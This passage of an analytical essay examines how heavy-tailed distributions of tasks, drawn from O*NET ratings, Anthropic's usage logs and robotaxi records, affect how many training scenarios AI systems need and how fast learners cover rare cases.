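The frequency ratings come from a survey. O*NET's *Supporting Statement B* explains that the contractor samples workplaces and then workers within each. It sometimes adds people from another source, such as a professional association's membership list. According to an O*NET description of the survey, all of the workers get a questionnaire about the tasks of their occupation, and in some occupations experts answer instead.

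O*NET's frequency scale has seven steps, and its *Task Categories* lists the second to the sixth as "more than yearly", "more than monthly", "more than weekly", "daily" and "several times daily". For each task, the database records the percentage of respondents who chose each step, with the sample size and standard error. The ratings file has 165,780 rows, which is exactly nine rows (seven for frequency and one each for importance and relevance) for 18,420 tasks, so nearly every task on the list seems to have a frequency rating.

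An analyst could rank tasks nationally by multiplying these frequencies by the number of people in each occupation. The ranking would be very rough because each frequency category covers a wide range. "More than yearly" could mean twice a year or eleven times, and "several times daily" could mean three times a day or seven.

The tail of such a ranking would also depend on how the list was made. Suppose an occupation has twenty tasks, four at each of the five steps above, and a worker does each task 4, 24, 100, 250 or 750 times a year, depending on its step. The eight most frequent tasks make up 89% of all the tasks done in a year, and the eight rarest make up 2.5%. A list of twenty broad tasks can show little of a heavy tail, because the rare situations are either hidden inside the broad tasks or missing from the list.

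The ratings can't reveal missing tasks, because they cover only tasks that somebody has already written down. The Good-Turing estimate can't help either, because the tasks were listed before anything was recorded. The same problem affected the neural network that sorted motorway scenes into a fixed catalogue.

The database has a file of 338 "emerging tasks", new or revised statements proposed for future data collection. The file is 1.8% as long as the main list, but that isn't an estimate of the missing mass, since an unlisted task might take up an hour of every working day or come up once in a career.

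The list also lags behind changes in work. The August release updated task ratings for 205 occupations, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists 912 occupations with data from workers or experts. If each year's main release updated about as many, covering all 912 would take more than four years.

O*NET analysts have sorted the tasks at several levels of detail. The 18,838 task statements link to 2,087 detailed work activities, which belong to 332 intermediate activities. An earlier version of the database grouped the intermediate activities into 41 general ones. A training set with one scenario for each general activity would cover all listed work at the broadest level, but about 0.2% of the task statements.

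### What people ask Claude to do

Unlike the government's list, logs of AI use include a count of actual cases. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses software to sort anonymised conversations by O*NET task. The index covers the chat service Claude.ai and the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai and 32% of API traffic in November 2025. It counted more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, about a sixth of the O*NET list. Modifying software to correct errors was the most common task on both services, with 6% of Claude.ai conversations and a tenth of API records.

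The Claude.ai figure rose from 21% in January 2025 to 23% in August. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it had fallen to 19% by February 2026, when the API figure was 33%.

Little of this drop seems to come from changes in people's work. Programmers were moving from the chat service to Claude Code, a programming tool whose traffic goes through the API. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up and asked about sports results, product comparisons and home maintenance.

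The distribution also depends on whether the system counts whole jobs or the smaller requests within them. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic's system labels as distinct tasks. Programming's share of API traffic therefore grew without making the top ten tasks much more dominant.

Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. This doesn't show that the missing mass is small, because the task types come from a list written in advance, not from the conversations themselves, and a new kind of request still has to go under one of the list's headings.

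### A rough exponent for AI use

If about 3,000 tasks followed Zipf's law exactly, the share of the top ten would determine the exponent. That share would be 17.5% for $s=0.8$, 25.1% for $s=0.9$ and 34.1% for $s=1$. The reported shares therefore correspond to exponents of about 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

The number of tasks is uncertain because a task missing from one sample may appear in the next. The last column of the table assumes that every task on the O*NET list occurs at least occasionally.

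| Sample | Share of the ten commonest tasks | $s$ with 3,000 tasks | $s$ with 18,838 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 24% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| API, November 2025 | 32% | 0.98 | 1.04 |

Making the list six times longer raises each exponent by less than 0.1, so the exponents depend less on the list's length than on the sample used.

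One point on a curve can't show that the curve is a power law. Any distribution in which the ten most common tasks hold 24% would give $s=0.89$ by this method, even if the other 2,990 tasks were all equally common.

Anthropic's September 2025 edition, which used data from August, has more data points. It plots the logarithm of each task's rank against the logarithm of its share of use and fits a straight line, with a slope of −1.13 for Claude.ai and −1.11 for the API. Because rank is on the vertical axis, the Zipf exponent is roughly the reciprocal of the slope's absolute value, or 0.88 for Claude.ai and 0.90 for the API. The ten most common API tasks made up 28% of traffic that month. Assuming 2,054 tasks, the number in one of the edition's charts, that share implies an exponent of 0.91, which agrees well with the 0.90 from the slope.

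The line is fitted only to tasks that each account for at least 0.1% of use. Its equation implies about 170 such tasks on Claude.ai and 160 on the API. So the fit is evidence only about roughly the most common 8% of the API's tasks, which do not include the tail.

In the same edition, the least common 80% of tasks account for 12.7% of use on Claude.ai and 10.5% on the API. With $s=0.9$ and 2,054 tasks, Zipf's law predicts 26.5%, about two and a half times the actual API figure. An exponent of 1.17 would match the 10.5%, but it would give the top ten tasks 52% of traffic instead of 28%.

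The frequencies of common tasks follow a fairly flat power law, but somewhere further down the list they start to fall much faster, so no single exponent fits both ends. The ESM's requests show the same pattern. In the API data, the faster fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because the sample had a million records and even the least common 80% of tasks averaged about 64 records each.

The bend greatly reduces the number of scenarios needed for a given coverage. The 411 most common API tasks make up 89.5% of use. If the power law from the top of the list held all the way down, the same coverage would take about 1,120 tasks.

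### How AI use differs from work

The bend may reflect what people use Claude for more than what they do at work. Anthropic attributes the low usage of some tasks partly to their rarity in life, since far more people debug software than negotiate circus contracts. But it also suggests that a single obstacle can keep a task out of the logs, such as reasoning that is too hard for Claude, data the firm can't access, or a missing regulatory approval. A task that thousands of people do every day could therefore look rare in the logs.

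The mix of occupations in the logs also differs greatly from the mix in employment. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, but those occupations have about 4% of American jobs. Transport, food preparation and construction are under-represented. If the logs contained computing work in proportion to employment, and each job produced about as many cases as any other, the share of the most common task would fall from 6% to about 0.7%. Another task would then be the most common, perhaps one from shop work or driving that rarely appears in the logs.

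Correcting the exponent this way requires knowing how common the tasks are within the occupations that use Claude least. Anthropic cautions that work done with Claude is not broadly representative of the American economy. It found that in about 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks have appeared in its data. In the rest, more than three quarters of the listed tasks have never appeared, although people presumably still do them.

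A user's occupation is also hard to infer from a conversation. In the index's June 2026 edition, Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many managers evidently use Claude for work that O*NET lists under other occupations.

Even within one occupation, a task's share of the logs can differ from its share of working time. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions for a study released in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Scientists in an accompanying survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

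These differences are a particular problem for a developer who ranks new training scenarios by how common the tasks are in its own logs. People use a model most for tasks it already does well, and more scenarios for those tasks add no coverage. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeds at most of the tasks in its logs, but less often at those that would take a person longer. The most valuable new scenarios may be for tasks that users tried once, got poor results on and stopped requesting.

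### The calendar

Each edition of the index before June 2026 used a sample from a single week, such as 5 to 12 February. Many work tasks follow the calendar, so even a large sample from one week can miss them completely. If an accountant does a task in only one week of the year, a random week has about a one in 52 chance of including it, whether the sample contains a thousand conversations or a million.

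The June 2026 edition, which used continuous sampling, shows how much the mix of conversations can change from day to day. On 14 April, the day before the American deadline for tax returns, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. The share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

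Estimating the missing mass from such records would require treating a day or a week as one draw, as Eriksson does with a day's catch of butterflies. A million conversations from one February week would then count as seven draws at most, all from the same season.

### Many situations inside one task

Anthropic also sorts the same API traffic into categories that its software builds from the conversations instead of taking them from the O*NET list. The traffic looks more concentrated when the categories are broader. In August 2025, the ten largest categories at the broadest level of this second sorting held 44% of traffic, while the ten most common O*NET tasks held 28%.

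The June 2026 edition adds a still coarser sorting, which groups conversations by what Claude produced into a little over 30 kinds of output. Explanations made up 17% of conversations in the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. Documents and reports made up 15% and guidance 11%, bringing the total for these three types to 43%. An exponent fitted to any one of these lists would depend on how the work was sorted as much as on the work itself.

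Judging by prices, O*NET tasks also seem far too broad to serve as types for training. One $2,000 scenario for each of the 411 most common API tasks would cost $822,000 in total and cover nearly 90% of use. If that were enough, no developer would need to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on environments, as Wing VC estimates that Anthropic does. Nearly all of DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub would fall under a handful of O*NET tasks, such as correcting errors in software. Some of those coding tasks may be practice at the same skill, but others must differ in ways that O*NET doesn't record.

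Office procedures vary in this way too. A purchase order usually goes through a fixed series of steps, but someone may skip an approval, an invoice may have the wrong amount, or a supplier may change its bank details halfway through. Each distinct sequence of steps is called a variant. Firms can count their variants with process mining, which reconstructs the path of every case from the time-stamped entries in business software.

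The number of variants needed to cover most cases grows quickly with the length of a procedure. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and each step independently goes wrong in one particular way in 5% of cases. The standard path then accounts for 60% of cases, and adding the ten variants with a single deviation brings coverage to 91%. If the procedure has thirty steps with the same error rate, the standard path accounts for only 21% of cases. The thirty single deviations bring this to 55%, and the 435 variants with two deviations bring it to 81%. Covering 90% of cases takes 11 variants for the ten-step procedure and about 3,270 for the thirty-step one.

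Each procedure would count as one task on the O*NET list, but the longer one has a much heavier tail, even though none of its steps is less reliable. Real deviations are rarely independent. A supplier who sends one wrong invoice will probably send another, which concentrates cases in fewer variants. Steps can also go wrong in more than one way, which spreads cases over more variants.

A system may not need a separate scenario for each of the 3,270 variants. If it can learn each deviation separately and then handle any two or three together, 31 scenarios are enough for the long procedure.

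### Pooling the records of several workplaces

A firm with too few examples of its rare cases could share records with others. Hospitals, for instance, could combine their lists of operations. How much this helps depends on whether the rare cases are the same everywhere.

Suppose ten firms have 10,000 records each, and all their cases come from the same million types with $s=1$. One firm's records leave 47% of future cases uncovered, and the pooled 100,000 records leave 31%. Now suppose only half of each firm's cases come from a shared list like this, and the other half come from a list of the same shape that is unique to the firm. Each firm's own records then leave about 52% uncovered, and pooling reduces this only to about 44%, because the other nine firms' records contain nothing about its private half.

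Pooling therefore reduces the uncovered share in both examples, but the share remains large. The second example is probably closer to most offices, which have their own software, customers and rules. A training scenario built from one office's records may therefore be useless to another.

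## Which is harder to cover, driving or work?

Driving and work records show opposite ends of the distribution. Waymo's count gives the share of miles that were rare, while Anthropic's logs give the share of use that went to the most common tasks.

| | Driving | Work |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers counted | Miles in Waymo's logs | Conversations with Claude and business requests to it |
| Grain | From ten manoeuvres to about 5,000 combinations of features | 18,838 listed tasks, most of them broad |
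| Size of the common part | All but about 0.03% of miles | 19% to 33% of use for the ten most common tasks |
| Knowledge of the tail | Its rough share of miles, but not how many types it contains | Very little, because tasks outside the list can't appear |
| Cost of an error | From a short delay to a death | Usually the value of the task, occasionally far more |

We can't use these figures to compare exponents for driving and work, because they describe different parts of the two distributions and use different units. A mile may contain dozens of decisions or none, and a conversation with Claude may be one question or an afternoon of programming.

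It is easier to compare how much coverage each one needs before a system is useful.

### What a gap costs

Suppose that a system gains $v$ on every case it covers and loses $L$ on every case it doesn't, and that nobody checks its work. It breaks even when the uncovered share is

$$\frac{v}{v+L}$$

A program that drafts replies to customers might save $20 with a good draft and waste $20 of staff time with a bad one, so it is worth having if it covers more than half of the cases. A driverless car might earn $2 a mile and do $2 million of damage in a crash. If every uncovered mile ended in a crash, fewer than one mile in a million could be uncovered for the car to make money. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.5 and unlimited types of situation, the program would need scenarios for the two most common types, and the car would need them for about 590 billion.

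No company has built 590 billion scenarios, yet Waymo's cars have about one serious crash per 90 million miles. One likely reason is that the car can avoid a crash in most unfamiliar situations by slowing down or stopping, even if no training scenario covers them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, describes a similar fallback, in which cars that can't reach their remote helpers in time typically pull over. Stopping can also do harm, as when a Waymo car blocked a fire truck. An office program can usually stop with less harm, by leaving the item in somebody's queue.

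Office work also has rare, costly cases, and records of them are scarce. In an essay on running large computer services, Dave Beckett estimates that a well-run service produces a couple of dozen useful failure reports a year, while coding models trained on millions of problems with checkable answers. He compares training on such reports to training a self-driving system on real crash footage alone. If 18 of 24 failures were each the only one of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate would give a 75% chance that the next failure would be of a new kind. Letting a model practise on the live service would produce more examples, but each attempt would put real customers' traffic at risk.

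### Jobs with linked steps

A more common exception is a job in which one bad step spoils the rest, such as settling an insurance claim or moving a company's accounts to new software. If a job has 20 steps and the system covers a share $c$ of the situations at each step, it completes a share $c^{20}$ of such jobs, assuming that gaps at different steps are independent.

| Coverage of each step | Jobs completed | Scenarios needed if $s=1.5$ |
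|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 59 |
| 95% | 36% | 234 |
| 99% | 82% | about 5,900 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 586,000 |

The last column assumes that the situations at all 20 steps come from one list with unlimited types. Going from 36% of jobs to 82% then takes 25 times as many scenarios, and going from 82% to 98% takes 100 times as many again.

The 36% figure assumes that gaps at different steps are independent. If the same 5% of jobs caused trouble at every step, the system would complete 95% of jobs. If no job had trouble at more than one step, it would complete none, since 20 steps with 5% each would use up all the jobs. Real work probably falls between 36% and 95%, because a customer with unusual papers tends to cause trouble at several steps.

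These percentages also apply only if nobody can step in partway through a job. Suppose each step takes a person six minutes, so the job takes two hours. At 95% coverage, a job has one uncovered step on average. If a person has to redo every failed job from the start, the average job takes 77 minutes of human time. If the system instead hands over only the uncovered steps, and the person needs 20 minutes to read the file each time, the average is 26 minutes.

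That saving depends on the system detecting when it is stuck. If it fails to detect half of the uncovered steps and carries on, 40% of finished jobs will contain at least one unnoticed error.

### Handing rare cases to people

Robotaxi companies already work this way, with remote assistants who usually advise the car and don't drive it. Koopman argues that this is safe only under four conditions. The car has to request help when it needs it. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request, such as whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Finally, the company has to train and monitor assistants well enough to keep dangerous mistakes rare, because the car can't detect them.

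He considers the first condition far from solved because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The fourth condition failed in the Austin school bus case, where the car followed a wrong answer. All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this.

The third condition is partly about delay. According to Markey's office, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Koopman thinks an assistant could take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. If he is right, a tenth of a second of network delay matters much less than how long the car can safely wait.

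All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help, but staffing figures give a rough upper limit for Waymo. About 70 assistants are on duty for 3,000 cars, which drive over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 340 miles of driving for every hour an assistant works. If each request takes one minute and the assistants do nothing else, the cars can average at most about one request every six miles.

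At the other extreme, the cars might request help only in the one mile in 3,100 that Waymo's reviewers would call long-tail. That would be about 1,300 requests a week, leaving the assistants nine hours for each. So either the cars request help much more often than that, probably in common but ambiguous situations, or most assistants are waiting for an emergency.

The December 2025 power cut shows why a company might want some assistants waiting. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour, at unrelated times. On average, 50 cars need help at once, and the number exceeds 70 less than 1% of the time, so 70 assistants are almost always enough. But a blackout makes the requests arrive together. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. If a tenth of those cars had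 needed help at the same moment, they would have required 83 assistants.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in that area, according to the filing. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to fetch the car. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. It has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, and a way to notify all the cars that a district has no power so that they send fewer requests. Neither change required a training scenario for each junction.

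No firm seems to have published how often its AI systems pass work to people across a whole office. Koopman's second and third conditions are easier to meet in an office than on the road, because a colleague can read the whole file before answering and most questions can wait until the next day without putting anyone in danger. The first condition is at least as hard to meet, because a wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks like a right one, whereas a stuck car is obvious to the drivers behind it.

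One solution is to have a person check everything. An essay in Fortune (2026) recommends language models for tasks where the work only has to be reasonably good, and says the work still needs monitoring and checking. This saves time on a letter that takes an hour to write and five minutes to read, but little on a calculation that the checker has to redo.

### Drift and redesign

Even complete coverage doesn't last. If a share $d$ of cases moves each year to types that didn't exist the year before, and the builder adds no scenarios, initial coverage $C$ falls to $C(1-d)^t$ after $t$ years. Over five years, coverage of 90% falls to 86% if $d$ is 1% and to 53% if $d$ is 10%.

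Nobody has measured $d$ for roads or offices. Office work probably changes faster, because software and tax rules change more often than traffic law and road layouts. But a robotaxi company also moves into new cities, each with its own customs. Koopman's examples from around Pittsburgh include chairs that residents leave in the street to reserve parking spaces and students who run across a busy road just before classes start.

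Unlike road users, firms can change the work so that rare cases stop occurring. A company can refuse invoices without an order number, or accept invoices only through a web form that rejects a wrong total. The thirty-step office procedure needed about 3,270 variants for 90% coverage. If better forms halved the error rate at each step, it would need 266. If the firm could also drop twenty of the steps, the procedure would need fewer than a dozen.

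Redesign moves some of the rare cases elsewhere. A supplier who can't fill in the form still has to be paid, so the case goes to a telephone line or to the supplier's own staff. A procedure with a dozen variants may not need AI, because ordinary software can follow a dozen fixed paths. Firms have been standardising and automating office work for decades, so the work that people still do probably contains more than its share of cases that are hard to standardise or automate.

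A robotaxi company can limit the situations its cars face by choosing its districts, staying off the streets in bad weather or suspending service, as Waymo did on the evening of the power cut. But it can't standardize how pedestrians behave the way an office can standardize requests with a form.

### Driving as a precedent for automating jobs

Several writers have used the slow arrival of driverless cars to predict how quickly AI will take over other work. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave the most detailed version of this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do what people can, is at least a decade away.

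Karpathy dates the first self-driving demonstrations to the 1980s and remembers a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. He explains the long wait since then as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and each further nine, such as 99% or 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He guesses that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

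If the work consists of building scenarios, the march of nines underestimates the work a heavy tail requires. Under Zipf's law with $s=1.5$, each nine takes a hundred times as many scenarios as the one before. For the work per nine to stay constant, frequencies would have to fall much faster. For example, if each type were 10% rarer than the type ranked just above it, every nine would take about 22 scenarios. Karpathy's rule could still describe Tesla's experience if better tools, more cars and better models made each later scenario take much less work, or if fixes generalised. His count of nines is too imprecise to show which of these happened.

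The number of nines needed also differs between jobs. Patel estimates that human drivers make one error per 400,000 miles, so if each mile counts as a case, a system would need more than five nines to match them. The program that drafts replies was useful before it reached its first nine. Karpathy accepts that failure does less harm in many tasks than in driving, but he argues that serious software is like driving, since one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He is right about code that handles personal data or money. The comparison is weaker for code that can run in a test system first and for documents that somebody reads before they take effect, because mistakes there can be caught before they do harm.

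Speed makes the software problem worse. As Patel notes in the interview, an AI agent writes code continuously, so it would do the amount of work in which a person makes one serious mistake much sooner than a person would. An agent that made as many errors as a human for the same amount of work could therefore make many more errors a year.

Patel also raised three objections to the analogy. First, much of the decade went into teaching cars to see and giving them some common sense, which today's general models already have, so moving a model to a new job might resemble moving a working car to a new city. Second, slow answers are more acceptable in office work, so the models can be much larger than those a car can use. Third, another copy of a model costs far less than another car.

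Karpathy largely accepted the second and third objections, and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. Those two points are good reasons to expect faster adoption once a system works, but they don't reduce the number of rare cases it has to handle. He was unconvinced by the first objection, because the models still made too many mistakes and he didn't think they generalised as well as it assumes. He was judging the models of 2025, so his reply may already be out of date, and the objection itself depends on experiments about generalisation.

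Karpathy also suspects that robotaxi companies have hidden their human workers instead of replacing them. Waymo's later figures only partly support this. With one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, Waymo still depends on people, especially in a blackout, but it uses far less labour than one driver per car. This comparison leaves out the staff who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

Other writers stress institutions more than rare cases. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which progress depends on feedback between research and use, and adoption waits for firms and laws to change. Its example is Waymo, whose development goes back twenty years. The argument fits licensed work such as medicine, where a regulator can hold up a system that performs well, better than it fits work that a firm can automate on its own computers without asking anyone.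 Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, objects to people who cite Waymo as a sign of coming mass unemployment, since the company maps each city slowly and at great cost. His objection is fair, but a slow rollout of cars is also weak evidence that office automation will be slow.

The Fortune essay on language models gives a reason for slow job losses that doesn't depend on driving or heavy tails. Programmers spend as much as 70% of their time on other things, mainly dealing with colleagues, so a system that covered all of the programming might save only 30% of their hours. Similarly, if a school's head spends 20% of the week on reports, automating the reports doesn't remove the need for a head.

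The founders of Mechanize, the company behind the estimate of computing costs for training tasks, don't mention driving in their two essays on the subject, but if they are right, driving is a poor precedent for work. Erdil and his co-founders argue in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) that models trained by reinforcement learning fail outside their training tasks because the environments are too few and too simple. With richer environments, they expect models to learn on the job from their own successes and failures, as people do. Such a system could keep up with drift without a new scenario for every change.

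*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) estimates that this would take about 10,000 years of training tasks, measured by how long a person would need to do them. By the same measure, the 600,000 maths problems used to train DeepSeek's R1 model amount to about six years. If each task took a person eight hours, 10,000 years would be about 11 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion. The paper proposes making tasks more cheaply by having models rebuild existing software, with the original program as the answer key.

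The founders have a commercial interest in this conclusion, as they do in their estimate of computing costs. Mechanize also lists Patel, who raised the objections to Karpathy's analogy, among its backers. Google completed a deal to hire talent from the company in September 2026, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The deal suggests that at least one large developer values the team's skills, but it doesn't show whether their forecast is right.

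The founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, are also less bullish than their business might suggest. In a 2025 interview with Patel, they put AGI about three decades away. They doubt that rebuilding software will be enough for full automation, because managing people and planning outside software need other abilities. They expect software engineering to be one of the first office jobs in which AI does most everyday tasks, but one of the last to disappear completely.

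## How does a heavy tail slow a system that learns from examples?

Mechanize's founders expect future systems to learn on the job from their own successes and failures. Such a system would encounter each type of situation only as often as it occurs, so a heavy tail would limit how fast it improves. Several mathematical theories address how severe this limit is. They differ mostly in how many examples of a rare type they assume a system needs.

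### If one example is enough

The simplest learner handles a type perfectly after one example and fails on every type it hasn't seen. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied this learner to explain why the errors of large neural networks tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data. Its error rate after $n$ random examples is the missing mass, which shrinks as $n^{-(1-1/s)}$ under Zipf's law. To bring the uncovered share down to $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs a number of examples proportional to

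$$\varepsilon^{-s/(s-1)}$$

With $s=2$ the power is 2, so cutting the uncovered share to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples. With $s=1.25$ the power is 5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as many.

Learning is slow because the types are unequally common, not because there are many of them. With 1,000 equally common types, the uncovered share falls to 1% after about 4,600 examples and to 0.01% after about 9,200. With $s=2$ and unlimited types, it falls to 1% after about 4,800 examples, but reaching 0.01% takes about 48 million. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes the same contrast, with exponential progress when each trial removes a fixed share of the uncertainty and power-law progress when the learner has to work through a tail of rare situations.

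Needing several examples of each type multiplies the total but doesn't change the power. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system that needs 100 examples of every type needs about 100 times as many examples in total, whatever the target. Near-duplicates also raise the total, since a thousand frames of one flooded road are closer to one example than to a thousand. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) points out that near-duplicates add less independent information than their number suggests.

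These formulas need $s$ above 1. The exponents from Anthropic's usage logs were between 0.8 and 1.04, and exponents of 1 or below only make sense for a finite list. On a finite list, the uncovered share eventually falls faster than the power law, because the learner has seen almost everything. Hutter found this with the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve fairly well at first, but with more data the error dropped below it.

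### Noise from the common cases

A neural network uses the same weights for every type of situation, so training on one type can disturb what it has learned about another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that this makes rare types much harder to learn. They run Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

In their example, nine cases in ten belong to one common type with two equally good answers. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the recording shows only the choice the driver made. The other tenth consists of rare types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, each with one correct answer. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent, shifting its weights slightly towards the recorded answer after each example.

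Suppose a rare type of example has probability $p$ and the network trains on $T$ examples. The type appears about $pT$ times, and each appearance moves the weights in the same direction, so the signal grows as $pT$.

The common cases push the weights too. Even when the network has learned that left and right are equally likely, each recording shows only one of them and pushes the weights that way. These pushes cancel on average, but their sum behaves like a random walk, with a typical size that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push falls along the direction that matters for a particular rare type, so the noise in that direction is about $\sqrt{T/d}$.

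To learn the type reliably, the network needs a signal at least as large as the noise:

$$pT\gtrsim\sqrt{T/d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

Under Zipf's law, the types rarer than $p$ together make up a share of cases proportional to $p^{(s-1)/s}$. A system that wants an uncovered share of $\varepsilon$ therefore has to learn types whose probability is about $\varepsilon^{s/(s-1)}$. Putting this into the formula gives

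$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2s/(s-1)}}$$

The power is twice that of the learner that needs one example. With $s=2$ the requirement grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and with $s=1.25$ as $\varepsilon^{-10}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-5}$. The table gives the increase in examples that cuts the uncovered share to a tenth:

| Zipf exponent | One example is enough | Noise from common cases |
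|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The power doubles because rarer types need more sightings. With $d=1{,}000$, a type that occurs once in 10,000 cases needs about 100,000 examples, which include ten sightings of it. A type that occurs once in a million cases needs about a billion examples, which include a thousand sightings.

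### How far the noise argument goes

By the same arithmetic, noise limits learning only for types rarer than about one in $d$. For a type that occurs once in 100 cases, the formula gives ten examples, but ten examples usually wouldn't include the type at all, and the network has to see it at least once. With $s=2$ and $d=1{,}000$, the types rarer than one in $d$ make up about 2.5% of cases. Noise would hardly slow a system that can leave 5% of cases uncovered, but it could greatly slow a driverless car, which has to cover more of them.

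Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example doesn't support their claim that heavy tails and ambiguity create "fundamental information-theoretic limits". Each rare type in it has one fixed answer, so a single sighting contains all the information a learner needs, and a lookup table would learn it at once. Hutter added random errors to the answers in his model and found that the power for Zipf-distributed data stayed the same, because his learner keeps a separate record for each type. The doubling comes from sharing weights under one training method.

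A builder can also change $p$, because it is the type's frequency in training and not on the road. Leaving out most of the ordinary driving removes most of the noise and makes every rare type more frequent. Feng, Sun and colleagues did something similar when they removed the uneventful stretches from their simulated traffic. Repeating rare recordings helps too, but only with types that somebody has recorded. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that further passes over the same text don't create new rare skills.

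The example is also designed to be hard, because the answers for the rare types can be chosen independently at random, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. On real roads, though, an unfamiliar object in the lane nearly always calls for slowing down. The network in the example has only one hidden layer, and the claim that deeper networks would do worse is a conjecture. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no training run that tests any of this.

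A test of the mechanism appeared in the same month in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, one of which was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order. Examples of the tasks appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand in each batch of text to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they also did well on examples held back from training.

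The researchers then measured how closely the updates from ordinary text lined up with the direction that helps on the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The alignment was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, for a model with 20 million parameters, and almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02, for a model with a billion. This is a fair test of Mobileye's idea because ordinary text is full of ambiguous cases, where many words can follow the same sentence.

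The result supports part of the argument, since small models lost what they had learned about a rare task before they saw it again. Interference was much weaker in the larger model, which fits the $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the formula and makes the argument less worrying for very large networks. Some interference remained because a random walk needs only a spread around zero, not a consistent push in one direction. Almost all the models had sixteen layers, so the conjecture about depth remains untested.

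The weakest part of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's case is their appeal to measurements of real language models. They cite the Chinchilla law, a 2022 formula for how a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls with training data, and put its exponent below 0.1. At 0.1, a hundredfold reduction in error takes $10^{20}$ times as much data. Huang and colleagues quote an exponent of about 0.51 from the same law, at which the same reduction would take about 8,000 times as much data. The original Chinchilla paper reported 0.28, at which it would take 14 million times as much. Part of the gap may arise because some fits first subtract the error that no amount of data can remove, which gives a larger exponent.

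The description of $s=2$ as "a moderate tail like natural language" seems to come from confusing two exponents. For word frequencies, $s$ is about 1 and Newman's $\alpha$ is about 2.

The analysis ends by directing readers to Mobileye's account of how its own driving agent gets around the problem, so the company gains if readers distrust pure end-to-end learning. The algebra is correct for the network described, but the company's interest is a reason to want an experiment on driving data.

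### Fitting examples that occur only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why it would be a mistake to ignore examples that occur only once, even if noise can prevent a network from learning a rare example. Feldman started from a puzzle about image classifiers. They often fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new images right. Textbook theory treats such close fitting as a fault.

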